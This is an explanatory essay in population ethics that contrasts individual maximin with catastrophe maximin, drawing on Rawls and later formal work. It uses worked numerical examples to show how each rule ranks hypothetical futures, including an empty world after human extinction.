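# Worst-off person or worst total outcome: two maximin rules for ranking AI futures, and what each says about extinction

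## Where the two readings of maximin come from

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Decision theorists apply it to choices under uncertainty, where the worst case is the worst way things could turn out. In the theory of justice, the same name refers to a rule for comparing distributions, where the worst case is that of the person or group who fares worst. The two rules can rank the same pair of futures in opposite orders, although they look so alike that people often treat them as one. Their rankings differ most sharply over some of the futures that people fear from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few of these contain extreme suffering, while in others humanity has gone extinct and nobody is left to be worst off.

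*Individual maximin* ranks outcomes by the lifetime welfare of their worst-off person. *Catastrophe maximin* ranks options by the total value of the worst state of the world each could lead to. Discussions of both rules usually cite the political philosopher John Rawls. He used a worst-case rule for uncertain choices and a worst-off rule for economic inequality in the same theory, and later had to explain more than once that they were different rules.

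### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose a homeowner is deciding whether to insure a house against fire. An *option* is something the chooser can do, such as buying insurance or going without it. A *state* is a way the world might turn out, such as the house burning down or not. An *outcome* is what an option yields in a state, such as a burnt house and a cheque from the insurer. Without insurance, the worst outcome is a burnt house and no cheque. With insurance, the worst outcome is much less bad, so under maximin the homeowner insures without estimating how likely a fire is.

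In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) illustrates maximin with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. A person must pick one of three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances holds.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

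Maximin selects decision 3, which guarantees at least $500, whatever the probabilities of the three circumstances. The more familiar method weights each entry by its probability and adds the results. If the probabilities were 10%, 10% and 80%, decision 2 would be worth $1,110 on average and decision 3 $750, so the familiar method would select decision 2.

That indifference to probability makes maximin a poor general rule, and Rawls thought so too. His own counterexample is a choice between a gamble that pays either 0 or *n* and another that pays either 1/*n* or 1. For *n* = 1,000 the choice is between "nothing or a thousand" and "a thousandth or one", and a follower of maximin must take the second gamble for the sake of the thousandth. This is absurd in nearly every setting. (Not quite every setting: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* points out that someone who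 needs exactly that 1/*n* to stay alive would be right to take it.)

So when is the rule sensible? Rawls borrows an answer from the economist William Fellner, who picked out three features of a situation that speak for it:

- **No reliable probabilities.** The chooser has no sound basis for estimating how likely the various states are.
- **Little to gain above the guaranteed minimum.** The best worst case is already satisfactory, and the chooser cares little about doing better than that.
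- **Intolerable alternatives.** Every other option could end in something the chooser can hardly accept.

In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, Rawls (2001) adds that these conditions need not all hold in full. If the alternatives really are intolerable and the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory, partial ignorance of the probabilities is enough. He gives ignorance a fairly minor role and relies mostly on the other two conditions.

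### The original position and the difference principle

Rawls wanted principles of justice for a society of free and equal citizens who disagree about religion and about what makes a life good. He used a thought experiment that he called the *original position*, in which a group of parties must agree, once and for all, on the principles that will govern their society's main institutions. They choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, knowing general facts of economics, psychology and biology but not their own class, race, sex, talents or convictions, nor their society's history or wealth. Each party acts as a trustee for the citizen they represent, and the parties work through a fixed list of conceptions of justice, comparing two at a time.

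Since the parties do not know what their citizens want from life, they try to secure what Rawls calls *primary goods*, the things citizens need whatever their aims. He lists basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and of occupation, the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

Rawls argues that the parties would put equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity. The *difference principle* applies only within institutions that already meet both demands, and it requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Suppose an equal division would leave every class with 10 units of income, while higher pay for scarce skills would raise output enough to give the lowest class 14 and the highest 40. The difference principle favours the unequal scheme. It forbids a further change that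 would raise the highest class to 80 but reduce the lowest to 13, however large the total gain.

The three conditions apply to the choice between Rawls's principles and the principle of average utility, under which institutions should maximise the average welfare of society's members. Behind the veil, the parties have no probabilities to work with. Rawls's principles guarantee them at least the position of the least advantaged in a society with secure equal liberties, which he regards as quite satisfactory. In some realistic circumstances, average utility could permit a majority to restrict a small minority's religious freedom because the majority gained more than the minority lost. A trustee who did not know which group his citizen belonged to could not accept that risk.

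The economist John Harsanyi objected that a rational party who knows nothing about the odds should treat every position as equally likely, and would therefore choose to maximise average utility. Rawls answers that the stakes are high, because the parties choose once, cannot renegotiate, and set the conditions for everything else their citizens will ever do. This is a reasonable answer for religious liberty, which few people would risk losing for more income. Rawls also concedes to Harsanyi that the parties can count as maximising expected utility, provided that "utility" means only the order in which the alternatives serve a citizen's fundamental interests. Their dispute is then less about the logic of choice than about how bad the bad positions are.

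### How the worst state and the worst-off person come apart

Behind the veil, a party does not know which social position its citizen will occupy. The positions therefore play the part of the uncertain states. Write $u_i(a)$ for the share of primary goods that goes to position $i$ under principle $a$. A cautious party chooses the principle that achieves

$$\max_a \min_i u_i(a).$$

The formula can be read as a rule for uncertainty, which requires the party to make its own worst possible result as good as it can. It can also be read as a rule of distribution, which requires making the worst-off position as good as possible. The worst state is the worst-off person's position because each "state" is one person's place in society.

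Now take away the veil and let someone compare whole futures. A state is no longer one person's position. It is a way the entire world might turn out, with a full population in it (or none). The measure changes as well. *Lifetime welfare* is how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it, written as a number that can be compared between people. Its zero is the *neutral level*: lives above it are worth living and lives below it are not. Let $w_i(a,s)$ be the lifetime welfare of person $i$ if the chooser takes option $a$ and the world turns out to be in state $s$. On the simplest measure of total value, which just adds people's welfare together, catastrophe maximin selects the option that achieves

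$$\max_a \min_s \sum_i w_i(a,s),$$

whereas individual maximin ranks each outcome by $\min_i w_i(a,s)$. One minimum runs over states and the other runs over people.

A small example shows how the two rules differ. A town of 100 residents must build one of two flood defences. If no flood comes, everyone has a lifetime welfare of 12 whichever defence the town builds. If a flood comes, the first defence lets some water in everywhere and leaves each resident at 4, for a total of 400. The second diverts the water onto a single house, leaving 99 residents at 10 and one at −5, a life not worth living, for a total of 985. The flood is the worst state under either defence, so catastrophe maximin selects the second defence, because 985 is more than 400. Individual maximin ranks the flood outcome under the first defence above the one under the second, because 4 is more than −5, and ranks the two dry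 outcomes equally.

The town example also shows that the two rules compare different things. Individual maximin ranks outcomes but includes no method for handling uncertainty about which one will occur. This causes little difficulty in the flood case, because the outcomes without a flood are the same. When every state matters, someone using individual maximin needs a further rule for weighing the states against each other.

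Totals also depend on how many people there are. Rawls notes that if a society's population doubles while everything else stays equal, its total utility doubles and its average stays the same. The welfare of the worst-off person doesn't change either. So a vast population can give a future a very high total without raising its minimum.

### Rawls's separation of the two

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as an equity criterion and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. In 2001 he again distinguished the two, describing their formal resemblance as misleading and blaming his own 1971 exposition for the widespread belief that the difference principle rests on an extreme aversion to uncertainty. He kept the name "difference principle" for what many other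 writers call "maximin", partly to discourage the confusion.

Rawls had a substantive reason for this. He splits the argument from the original position into two comparisons. The one described above, against average utility as the sole principle, uses the maximin rule as a guide, and he thinks it quite decisive for the basic liberties. The other compares the difference principle with a milder rival that keeps the liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees everyone a social minimum, and beyond that maximises average utility. He does not use the maximin rule in this second comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that he couldn't, because a citizen at the bottom of the milder society still has rights and enough to live on. The alternative is therefore no longer intolerable, and one of the three conditions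 fails.

Rawls instead argues mainly from reciprocity. Under the difference principle, the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off, whereas under the milder alternative they sometimes do, as long as nobody falls below the minimum. He admits that this second comparison is less conclusive than the first.

Defenders of applying individual maximin to whole futures cannot appeal to uncertainty about the future, because Rawls's case for favouring the worst-off does not depend on uncertainty. Reciprocity does not carry over easily either, because it is a relation between people who produce things together, and the inhabitants of two alternative futures do not. Catastrophe maximin can appeal more plausibly to the three conditions, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied maximin to catastrophic risks. But its defenders have to show that the conditions hold for the catastrophe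 in question, and the difference principle does not support their case.

Scholars also disagree somewhat over the formal definition of the difference principle. Boyer (2024), in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*, observes that they usually follow the economist Amartya Sen in identifying it with *leximin*, which is individual maximin with a tie-break. If the worst-off are equally badly off in two outcomes, leximin compares the second worst-off, and so on upwards.

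### From social positions to whole worlds

Rawls built his theory for what he calls the *basic structure* of a society, a much narrower subject than the ranking of futures. The basic structure is the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and, in some form, the family, taken as one system. His principles do not directly govern churches or universities, and he treats justice between peoples separately. He describes the theory as a political conception for a modern democratic society under reasonably favourable conditions, and explicitly not as a moral doctrine that covers all subjects.

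Rawls also uses "worst-off" in a narrow sense. The least advantaged are a representative group, the income class with the lowest expectations of primary goods over a complete life, rather than the single unluckiest individual. He assumes that they are cooperating members of society with needs and capacities in the normal range, and leaves the care of people with serious disabilities to other principles. He also rejects overall happiness as a measure of anyone's position.

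These limits protect the difference principle from a common-sense objection. It seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off a billion dollars should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. Rawls replies that the principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities, and that they will not arise in a society with equal liberties and open positions. Someone who ranks all conceivable worlds cannot give this reply, because in some of those worlds a tiny change for the worst-off accompanies a change of any size for people who are better off.

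Rawls considered that more ambitious project and declined it. He wrote that moral principles that hold for every possible world would belong to "the ethics of creation", the reflections of an omnipotent deity deciding which world to make. He granted that the subject has religious interest but thought it beyond human comprehension, because a problem of choice is well defined only when natural laws and other constraints limit the alternatives.

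Individual maximin, as a rule for ranking worlds, is therefore an extension by other people. It replaces institutions with entire outcomes, representative groups with individual people, and primary goods with lifetime welfare. The last replacement matters most when extinction is one of the outcomes. Lifetime welfare has a neutral level, below which a life is bad for the person who lives it. An index of liberties, opportunities and income ranks social positions but has no such level, and without one we could not ask whether a world of miserable people is worse than a world with no people.

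## How each rule ranks the same futures

Ranking options with uncertain results takes two steps. Each outcome contains many people, and their lifetime welfare has to become one figure for the outcome. Each option has several possible outcomes, and their figures have to become one figure for the option. For people, the obvious candidates are the minimum and the sum. For states, they are the minimum and the *expected value*, an average in which each state counts in proportion to its probability. If $p_s$ is the probability of state $s$, there are four combinations:

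| Rule | Over people | Over states | Value of option $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum | minimum | expected value | $\sum_s p_s \min_i w_i(a,s)$ |
| Minimum of totals | sum | minimum | $\min_s \sum_i w_i(a,s)$ |
| Minimum of minimums | minimum | minimum | $\min_s \min_i w_i(a,s)$ |
| Expected total | sum | expected value | $\sum_s p_s \sum_i w_i(a,s)$ |

Catastrophe maximin adds up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome, then takes the lowest total. Individual maximin takes the welfare of the worst-off person in each outcome but doesn't specify how to combine outcomes, so it can use either the expected minimum or the minimum of minimums. Economists commonly judge policies by the expected total, which uses no minimum.

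Writers have used "maximin" for all three rules that contain a minimum. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, call the expected minimum "Expectational Maximin" and describe the minimum of totals as total utilitarianism with maximin for social risk. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls the minimum of minimums the "Strict Maximin Difference Principle". He distinguishes the difference principle from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which he traces to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's rule doesn't specify what makes an outcome bad, so it becomes catastrophe maximin if outcomes are measured by their totals and the minimum of minimums if they are measured by their worst-off person.

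### Four worlds of a thousand people

Suppose for now that there is no uncertainty, and that the same 1,000 people would live in each of four worlds. (An empty world has no worst-off person and needs separate treatment.)

| World | Lives | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 999 at +50, one at −100 | 49,850 | −100 |
| G | 1,000 at +10 | 10,000 | +10 |
| B | 1,000 at −1 | −1,000 | −1 |
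| H | 1,000 at −100 | −100,000 | −100 |

Ranking by total gives A, G, B, H, from best to worst. Ranking by the worst-off person puts G first, then B, with A and H tied for last.

The two rules rank A and B in opposite orders. Moving from B to A gives 999 people 51 more each, which turns lives slightly worse than neutral into very good ones, and one person loses 99. Adding up welfare puts A higher, because the gains total 50,949 and the loss is only 99. Individual maximin puts B higher, because the worst-off person has −1 in B and −100 in A. The 999 gains would not change that ranking even if each were a thousand times larger.

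In *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, Zuber (2018) derives this seemingly extreme result from premises that sound much milder. The first is that well-off people should accept limited sacrifices for someone much worse off. For any gain to a single worst-off person, there is some smaller loss that each of the others should bear in exchange, however many others there are, as long as the gainer ends up no better off than they do. Zuber also assumes that it makes no difference who occupies which position, and that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it. Finally, he assumes that if each of two groups has an outcome at least as good as before, so does the population they form together. From these premises he proves that, between two populations of the same size, the one with the higher minimum is better.

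These modest premises are enough to rank B above A. Suppose that a gain of 50 for one very badly off person justifies a loss of 1 for each of any number of better-off people. Sixty copies of A contain 60 people at −100 and 59,940 at +50. If we raise one of the sufferers to −50 and take 1 from each of the 59,940, the result is by assumption at least as good. Repeating this for all 60 sufferers leaves them at −50 and everyone else at −10. So 60 copies of a world with one person at −50 and 999 at −10 are at least as good as 60 copies of A, and a single copy must therefore be at least as good as A. Everyone in B, at −1, is better off than anyone in that world, so B is better than A.

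The argument is open to challenge where it says "any number". Someone who ranks by totals will reject the exchange at the first step, because they count 59,940 losses of 1 as far worse together than one gain of 50. The argument should persuade only people who already believe that small losses to many people never add up to a reason for leaving one person in agony. Many people do believe that, at least about some cases.

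### The tie between A and H

The tie is harder to defend. In H, 999 people are each 150 worse off than in A and nobody is better off, yet individual maximin ranks the two futures equally because the worst-off person is at −100 in both.

Leximin breaks the tie between A and H in favour of A, because the second worst-off person is at +50 in A and −100 in H. B stays above A because its worst-off person is better off than A's. The full leximin order, from best to worst, is G, B, A, H.

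If the one sufferer in A were at −101 instead of −100, the worst-off people in A and H would no longer be tied, and leximin would rank H above A. This one-unit change would reverse leximin's ranking, although 999 people are each 150 worse off in H. Maximin would also rank H above the altered A, but it ranked the two equally before the change, so its ranking would not reverse. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, describe the choice between maximin and leximin as generally a choice between two axioms. Maximin violates *Strong Pareto*, which requires an outcome to be better whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Leximin violates *Continuity*, which rules out sudden reversals like the one above.

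Rawls accepted the leximin version in 1971. According to Gustafsson, the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* treats the difference between the versions as unimportant in practice. That may be true for income classes in a working economy, where the prospects of one class tend to move with those of the next, but the difference matters for whole worlds because maximin without a tie-break is indifferent between A and H.

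### Choosing under uncertainty

Now suppose someone can choose A for certain, B for certain, or a gamble with a 95% chance of G and a 5% chance of H.

| Option | Expected minimum | Minimum of totals | Minimum of minimums | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on G or H | **4.5** | −100,000 | −100 | 4,500 |
| A for certain | −100 | **49,850** | −100 | **49,850** |
| B for certain | −1 | −1,000 | **−1** | −1,000 |

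The three rules that share a name select three different options. The expected minimum selects the gamble despite its 5% chance of H, the worst world in the set, and would do so until that chance reached 10%. So individual maximin protects the worst-off person within each outcome but is not necessarily cautious about which outcome occurs. How it treats risk depends entirely on the step its user adds.

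The table has no column for leximin because an expected value requires one number for each outcome, and Gustafsson points out that no such numbers can represent a leximin ranking. Combining leximin's tie-break with a rule for uncertainty therefore requires a more complicated method.

Taking the minimum over states has its own odd results when people share a risk. In one of Gustafsson's cases, the risky option gives Alice and Bob a 99% chance of 101 each and a 1% chance of 1 each, while the certain option gives Alice 2 and Bob 3. The minimum of minimums selects the certain option because 2 is more than 1. Yet the risky option leaves Alice and Bob equally well off however it turns out, and gives each an expected welfare of 100. Gustafsson thinks that preferring the certain option on grounds of justice confuses justice with aversion to risk. Catastrophe maximin also selects the certain option,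 because its worst total is 5 and the risky option's is 2. Defenders of catastrophe maximin can reply that they reserve it for situations without reliable probabilities, and here the probabilities are known.

### Maximin before and after the uncertainty resolves

The expected minimum finds the worst-off person in each state and then averages over states. Economists call this order *ex post*, because it applies maximin after the uncertainty has resolved. The reverse order, *ex ante*, averages over states for each person separately and then takes the lowest of those averages:

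$$\min_i \sum_s p_s\, w_i(a,s).$$

Mongin and Pivato compare the two in an example with two people and two policies, using income rather than welfare. The bad state has a 30% probability.

| | Person 1, bad state | Person 1, good state | Person 2, either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Insurance | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Without insurance, both people have an expected income of 2.5. With it, person 1 has an expected income of 2.4 and person 2 has 2. Maximin ex ante selects no insurance because the lowest expected income is then 2.5 rather than 2. Ex post, the lowest income without insurance is −1 in the bad state and 2.5 in the good one, for an expected value of 1.45. With insurance, the lowest incomes are 1 and 2, for an expected value of 1.7, so maximin ex post selects insurance. The two rules disagree whenever the probability of the bad state is between 20% and 40%. Below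 that range both select no insurance, and above it both select insurance.

Mongin and Pivato think that neither order is enough. Suppose a fair coin is tossed under each of three policies for two people. Under shared luck, the coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Under the lottery, it decides which of them gets 1 while the other gets 0. Under the fixed winner policy, the same person gets 1 and the other gets 0 however the coin lands. Ex ante, shared luck and the lottery tie at ½, and the fixed winner scores 0. Ex post, shared luck scores ½, while the lottery and the fixed winner tie at 0. An egalitarian would probably rank shared luck above the lottery, and the lottery above the fixed winner. An equal mixture of the two orders gives this ranking, with scores of ½, ¼ and 0, and Mongin and Pivato recommend mixtures of this kind as the best reconstruction of the difference principle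 under uncertainty.

Gustafsson reads Rawls as favouring the ex ante order, since Rawls compares people's expectations of primary goods. But how this order ranks the options can change as events unfold. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between 4 each and a coin toss that gives 9 to one of them and 1 to the other. Ex ante, the toss is better, because each of them can expect 5 from it. Once the coin has landed, one of them stands to get only 1, so if they can still switch to 3 each, the same rule now favours switching. They end up with 3 each when they could have had 4. If they foresee this, they will take the 4 at the start, which is still less than the 5 each could expect from tossing the coin and sticking with the result.

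The ex ante order is also hard to apply to whole futures, because it needs an expected welfare for every person, and someone who exists in only some states may not have one. Gustafsson and Spears (2023) note in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* that ex post rules avoid this problem. When it is uncertain who will ever be born, the expected minimum is therefore the more usable form of individual maximin.

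### A case against both rules

The expected minimum and catastrophe maximin have their own problems in such cases. Gustafsson and colleagues describe two prospects involving Ann and Bob. The two states are equally probable, and Ann exists only in state 1.

| | Prospect 1: Ann | Prospect 1: Bob | Prospect 2: Ann | Prospect 2: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| State 2 | does not exist | 7 | does not exist | 1 |

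Ann's situation is the same in both prospects, so the choice affects only Bob, who is sure to exist. Prospect 1 gives him an even chance of welfare 1 or 7, and Prospect 2 gives him an even chance of 1 or 9. Prospect 2 *stochastically dominates* Prospect 1 for Bob because his chance of reaching at least a given level of welfare is never lower under Prospect 2 and is sometimes higher. His chance of reaching at least 8, for example, is one half instead of zero. He can therefore prefer Prospect 2 whatever his attitude to risk.

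Both rules select Prospect 1. The lowest life is 1 or 7 under Prospect 1 and 1 in either case under Prospect 2, so the expected minimum is 4 for Prospect 1 and 1 for Prospect 2. The total is 2 or 7 under Prospect 1 and 10 or 1 under Prospect 2, so the minimum of totals is 2 for Prospect 1 and 1 for Prospect 2. The minimum of minimums is 1 for both. Of the four formulas, only the expected total selects Prospect 2, by 5.5 to 4.5.

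The reason is the state in which Bob has bad luck. In Prospect 1 it is state 1, where Ann is at 1 anyway, so the minimum can't be higher than that. In Prospect 2 it is state 2, where Bob is alone and his welfare is both the minimum and the total. The 9 he might get in state 1 doesn't improve Prospect 2's ranking under either rule. Gustafsson and Spears use the same kind of case against ranking prospects by expected average welfare, which also favours Prospect 1 here, by 4 to 3. Every life in the example is worth living, so the objection does not depend on whether lives not worth living are possible.

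Defenders of catastrophe maximin can again reply that the comparison for Bob depends on the two states being equally probable. Without probabilities, we can't say whether "1 or 7" is worse for him than "9 or 1". This reply is fair, but it limits the rule to cases where no usable probability estimates exist.

An egalitarian can defend Prospect 1 because it leaves Ann and Bob equal in the only state where they both exist, whereas Prospect 2 leaves them at 1 and 9. That equality may be worth reducing Bob's prospects. A defender of individual maximin cannot fully use this argument, because the rule is indifferent between 1 and 1 for the pair and 1 and 9. A better argument uses a principle that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended and Gustafsson discusses: if we know which option we would regard as best once we had full information, we should choose that option now. Someone who ranks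 outcomes by their worst-off person would find the prospects equally good on learning that state 1 held and would prefer Prospect 1 on learning that state 2 held, so they would not regret choosing Prospect 1 in either case. A follower of leximin could regret it, because leximin ranks 1 and 9 above 1 and 1. Gustafsson objects that the principle does not belong behind Rawls's veil, where the parties pursue their own interests. His objection does not apply to people who rank futures without a veil, but they still have to accept that their choice is worse for Bob and no better for Ann.

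Gustafsson and colleagues try to partly accommodate egalitarians. They consider an example from the economist Roger Myerson, in which Ann and Bob both certainly exist and each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0. Their luck can be shared, so that both get 1 or both get 0, or it can be opposite, so that one gets 1 and the other gets 0. Many egalitarians prefer shared luck, although each person's chances are the same either way. The dominance principle in the 2023 paper allows that preference, because it compares people's prospects only after rearranging the states in the same way for everyone who is sure to exist, and no such rearrangement turns shared luck into opposite luck. But the principle doesn't make this allowance for Ann in the table above, because she isn't sure to exist. An egalitarian may well ask why that should make the link between her luck and Bob's matter less.

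Much depends on this principle, because Gustafsson and colleagues combine it with five others to derive a general formula. We must be able to compare any two certain outcomes. It must not matter who has which life, and small changes in the welfare of a given population must not cause jumps. There must be at least one case in which adding a person with non-negative welfare is neutral. Finally, a prospect with an outcome at least as good in every state, and a better one in some state, must be better. Catastrophe maximin violates this last premise too, because an improvement in any state other than the worst leaves its verdict unchanged. A ranking that satisfies all six premises must value option $a$ at

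$$\sum_s p_s \sum_i \left[\varphi(w_i(a,s)) - \varphi(c)\right].$$

Here $\varphi$ is a continuous function that rises with welfare, and $c$ is the *critical level*, the lifetime welfare at which adding one more person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If $\varphi$ leaves welfare unchanged and $c$ is zero, the formula gives expected total welfare. If $\varphi$ rises more slowly at higher levels, an extra unit of welfare counts for more in a bad life than in a good one. The formula can therefore give extra weight to badly off people, but it cannot take a minimum over people or over states.

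It also excludes the preference for shared luck in Myerson's example. The six premises exclude that preference only in combination, so an egalitarian who keeps it must give up one of them. The theorem covers only outcomes in which at least one person exists, so it leaves open how to rank an empty world.

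## What individual maximin says about a world with nobody in it

Call the empty world E. It contains no one whose welfare counts. (Human extinction might not produce E, because it would not erase the people who have already lived, but suppose for now that it would.)

Individual maximin ranks G above B, and B above both A and H, but it cannot rank E, because a world with nobody in it has no worst-off person. Anyone who claims that individual maximin favours or opposes extinction has therefore added an assumption to the rule. Ranking worlds by total welfare needs no such assumption, because the total in an empty world is zero.

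We could leave E unranked. We could use the mathematical convention that the minimum of an empty set is plus infinity. Or we could choose a critical level, at which adding a person is neutral, and give E that value. The table shows which world ranks higher in each case.

| Value of E | Against G (worst-off +10) | Against B (worst-off −1) | Against A (worst-off −100) | Against H (worst-off −100) |
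|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unranked) | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Plus infinity | E | E | E | E |
| Critical level of +20 | E | E | E | E |
| Critical level of 0 | G | E | E | E |
| Critical level of −50 | G | B | E | E |

### Leaving E unranked

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, hold that because people who never exist have no interests, it makes no sense to say that someone gains by coming into existence, even with an excellent life. On their account, a person who is glad to have been born cannot be claiming that existence is better for them than nonexistence. So E is not worse than G for anyone, and H is not worse than E for anyone. If a world can be better only by being better for someone, we have no basis for ranking E.

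This argument would also rule out rankings that individual maximin already makes. Suppose the thousand people in G and the thousand people in B were entirely different people. Nobody would be better off in G than in B, since nobody would exist in both, but individual maximin would still rank G above B because it compares positions regardless of who occupies them. Someone who wants to leave only E unranked needs a narrower reason. The obvious one is that maximin compares lives with lives, and E has no life to compare. That is a fair description of the rule, but it doesn't show that no further judgement about E would be reasonable.

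Leaving E unranked also has serious drawbacks. In H, 1,000 people have terrible lives and nobody has a good one, yet we could not say that an empty world would be better. Leaving E unranked also would not stop anyone from choosing extinction. If a chooser may take any option unless another available option is better, they may choose E even when G is available, because G is not better than E. *Population ethics with thresholds*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, notes that most contributions to population ethics rule out such gaps by requiring a ranking to compare every possible pair of populations.

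### The minimum of an empty set

Mathematicians often set the minimum of an empty set at plus infinity, for a good reason. If we merge two groups of people, the lowest welfare in the merged group is the lower of the two groups' minimums:

$$\min(X \cup Y) = \min(\min X, \min Y).$$

For this to hold when $Y$ is empty, merging $X$ with nobody must leave the minimum of $X$ unchanged. The minimum of the empty group must therefore be at least as high as any welfare level that someone in $X$ could have. Similarly, an empty sum is zero because adding nobody must leave a total unchanged.

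If we set the value of E to plus infinity, extinction ranks above every inhabited world, including G and a world of eight billion people at +1,000. Creating the first person would always make things worse, however good that person's life.

The convention also gives strange results under uncertainty, making extinction either overwhelmingly attractive or irrelevant depending on how we combine the states. If we use the expected minimum, an option with a one-in-a-billion chance of E has infinite expected value, so it beats every option with no chance of E and ties with one that is 99% likely to produce E. If we use the minimum of minimums, plus infinity is never the lowest figure unless every state is empty, so a gamble on G or E scores 10, the same as G for certain, even if E is nearly certain.

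The convention is still sound in mathematics, where it keeps an equation true in a limiting case. But that gives us no reason to think that nobody existing is better than a thousand people living good lives.

Someone could reach a similar conclusion from an ethical premise. The philosopher Christoph Fehige did so with *antifrustrationism*, on which adding people can never make a population better and makes it worse if they have a frustrated preference. Almost everyone has at least one frustrated preference, however happy they are. Fehige accepted that no world can be better than an empty one, and thought the only alternative was a duty to procreate. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, replies that Fehige confuses a claim about which worlds are better with a claim about what people must do. We can rank a world of very satisfied people above an empty one and still deny that anyone has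 a duty to have children. Arrhenius compares Fehige's view to a theory with the highest possible critical level, and choosing that level openly makes the stakes easier to see.

### Giving E a critical level

Suppose we judge a world with one person at lifetime welfare $c$ to be exactly as good as a world with nobody. We can then rank E once we have a way to compare a one-person world with larger ones.

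Bossert (1990), in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*, supplied one. He combined familiar axioms for populations of a fixed size with an axiom about adding one further person to a society, and derived a version of maximin that covers both. Under this *plain maximin*, the world with the higher minimum is better, whatever the sizes of the two populations. The minimum of a one-person world is that person's own welfare, so a world with one person at $c$ has the value $c$. E is equally good and must have the same value. For any inhabited world $W$, then,

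$$E \text{ is better than } W \quad\text{if and only if}\quad c > \min_{i \in W} w_i.$$

Zero is the natural candidate for $c$, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "neutral". Blackorby and colleagues define a neutral life as one that is as good as a life without any experiences. This compares two lives for the person who lives them, whereas a critical level compares two worlds. They defend positive critical levels for rules that add up welfare, in order to avoid Derek Parfit's *repugnant conclusion* that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Plain maximin already avoids that conclusion, because no number of people at +0.1 can outrank a world whose worst-off person is at +10. The usual reason for a positive $c$ is therefore missing here, and a positive $c$ makes the rule rank extinction above more populated worlds.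 At $c = 20$, the rule implies that it would be better if the thousand people in G, who all have lives worth living, had never existed.

A negative $c$ is harder to defend. Blackorby and colleagues reject negative critical levels because they can make it good to create people whose lives are not worth living. They give the example of ranking by average welfare. If two people are at 6 and −14, the average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average, so this counts as an improvement even though the new person's life is not worth living. With $c = −50$ in our case, a world with one person at −40 would be better than a world with nobody.

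### Why a critical level of zero puts extinction above A

If $c$ is zero, E has the value 0 and A has the value −100, so extinction is better than A. The 999 flourishing people don't affect this ranking. E would still be better if we raised them from +50 to +1,000, or replaced them with eight billion others. It would still be better even if the sufferer's life were only just not worth living, at −0.01. G, however, is better than E.

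Zero is in fact more than the argument needs in the case of A, since any $c$ above −100 is enough. We can even do without a critical level, and without comparing the minimums of populations of different sizes:

1. A world of 1,000 people at −99 is better than A. This follows from individual maximin for populations of the same size.
2. If A were at least as good as E, then a world of 1,000 people at −99 would be better than E.
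3. A world of 1,000 people at −99 is not better than a world with nobody.
4. So A is not at least as good as E. If we can compare the two at all, E is better.

Few people will want to deny the third step, because everyone's life in that world is nearly as bad as the life of the sufferer in A, and nobody flourishes. Someone who objects that human existence has a value apart from anyone's welfare, in its art or its knowledge, is no longer ranking worlds only by their worst-off person. The second step assumes only that if one world is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

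Only the first step remains, and critics of maximin reject it on other grounds. Arrhenius considers almost the same pair of worlds. Maximin and leximin both favour the one where everyone suffers, and he objects that they impose a dictatorship of the worst-off. He proposes that enough large gains for other people must be able to outweigh a slight loss for one person.

Repeated often enough, such trades have a consequence that may trouble some readers. For any number of very bad lives, there is some larger number of very good lives such that the two groups together are at least as good as a population of the same size in which every life is slightly good. Arrhenius is not sure that this is counter-intuitive. He cites an observation by the philosopher Alastair Norcross that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would probably save many lives each year, and that few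 people think it clearly wrong not to have one. If convenience for many drivers can outweigh some deaths, great happiness for many people could presumably outweigh one terrible life. (The comparison is imperfect, because every driver shares in both the convenience and the risk, while the sufferer in A gets nothing from the other 999.)

A critic who takes this line can keep A above E, but has given up individual maximin before extinction comes up. Most of the reasons to doubt the ranking of E above A also apply to the ranking of 1,000 people at −99 above A.

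The conclusion also concerns outcomes that are certain to happen. If an option leads to either G or A, and $c$ is zero, the option is better than certain extinction under the expected minimum as long as the chance of A is below one in eleven. Under the minimum of minimums, certain extinction is better however small that chance is.

### How one person can outrank a thousand

Plain maximin ignores how many people there are, which has odd results even when a world isn't empty. A world with one person at +11 outranks G, where 1,000 people are at +10. It would also outrank a world with eight billion people at +50 and one at +10. In general, as Zuber points out, a world with a single person outranks any world whose worst-off member is worse off than that person.

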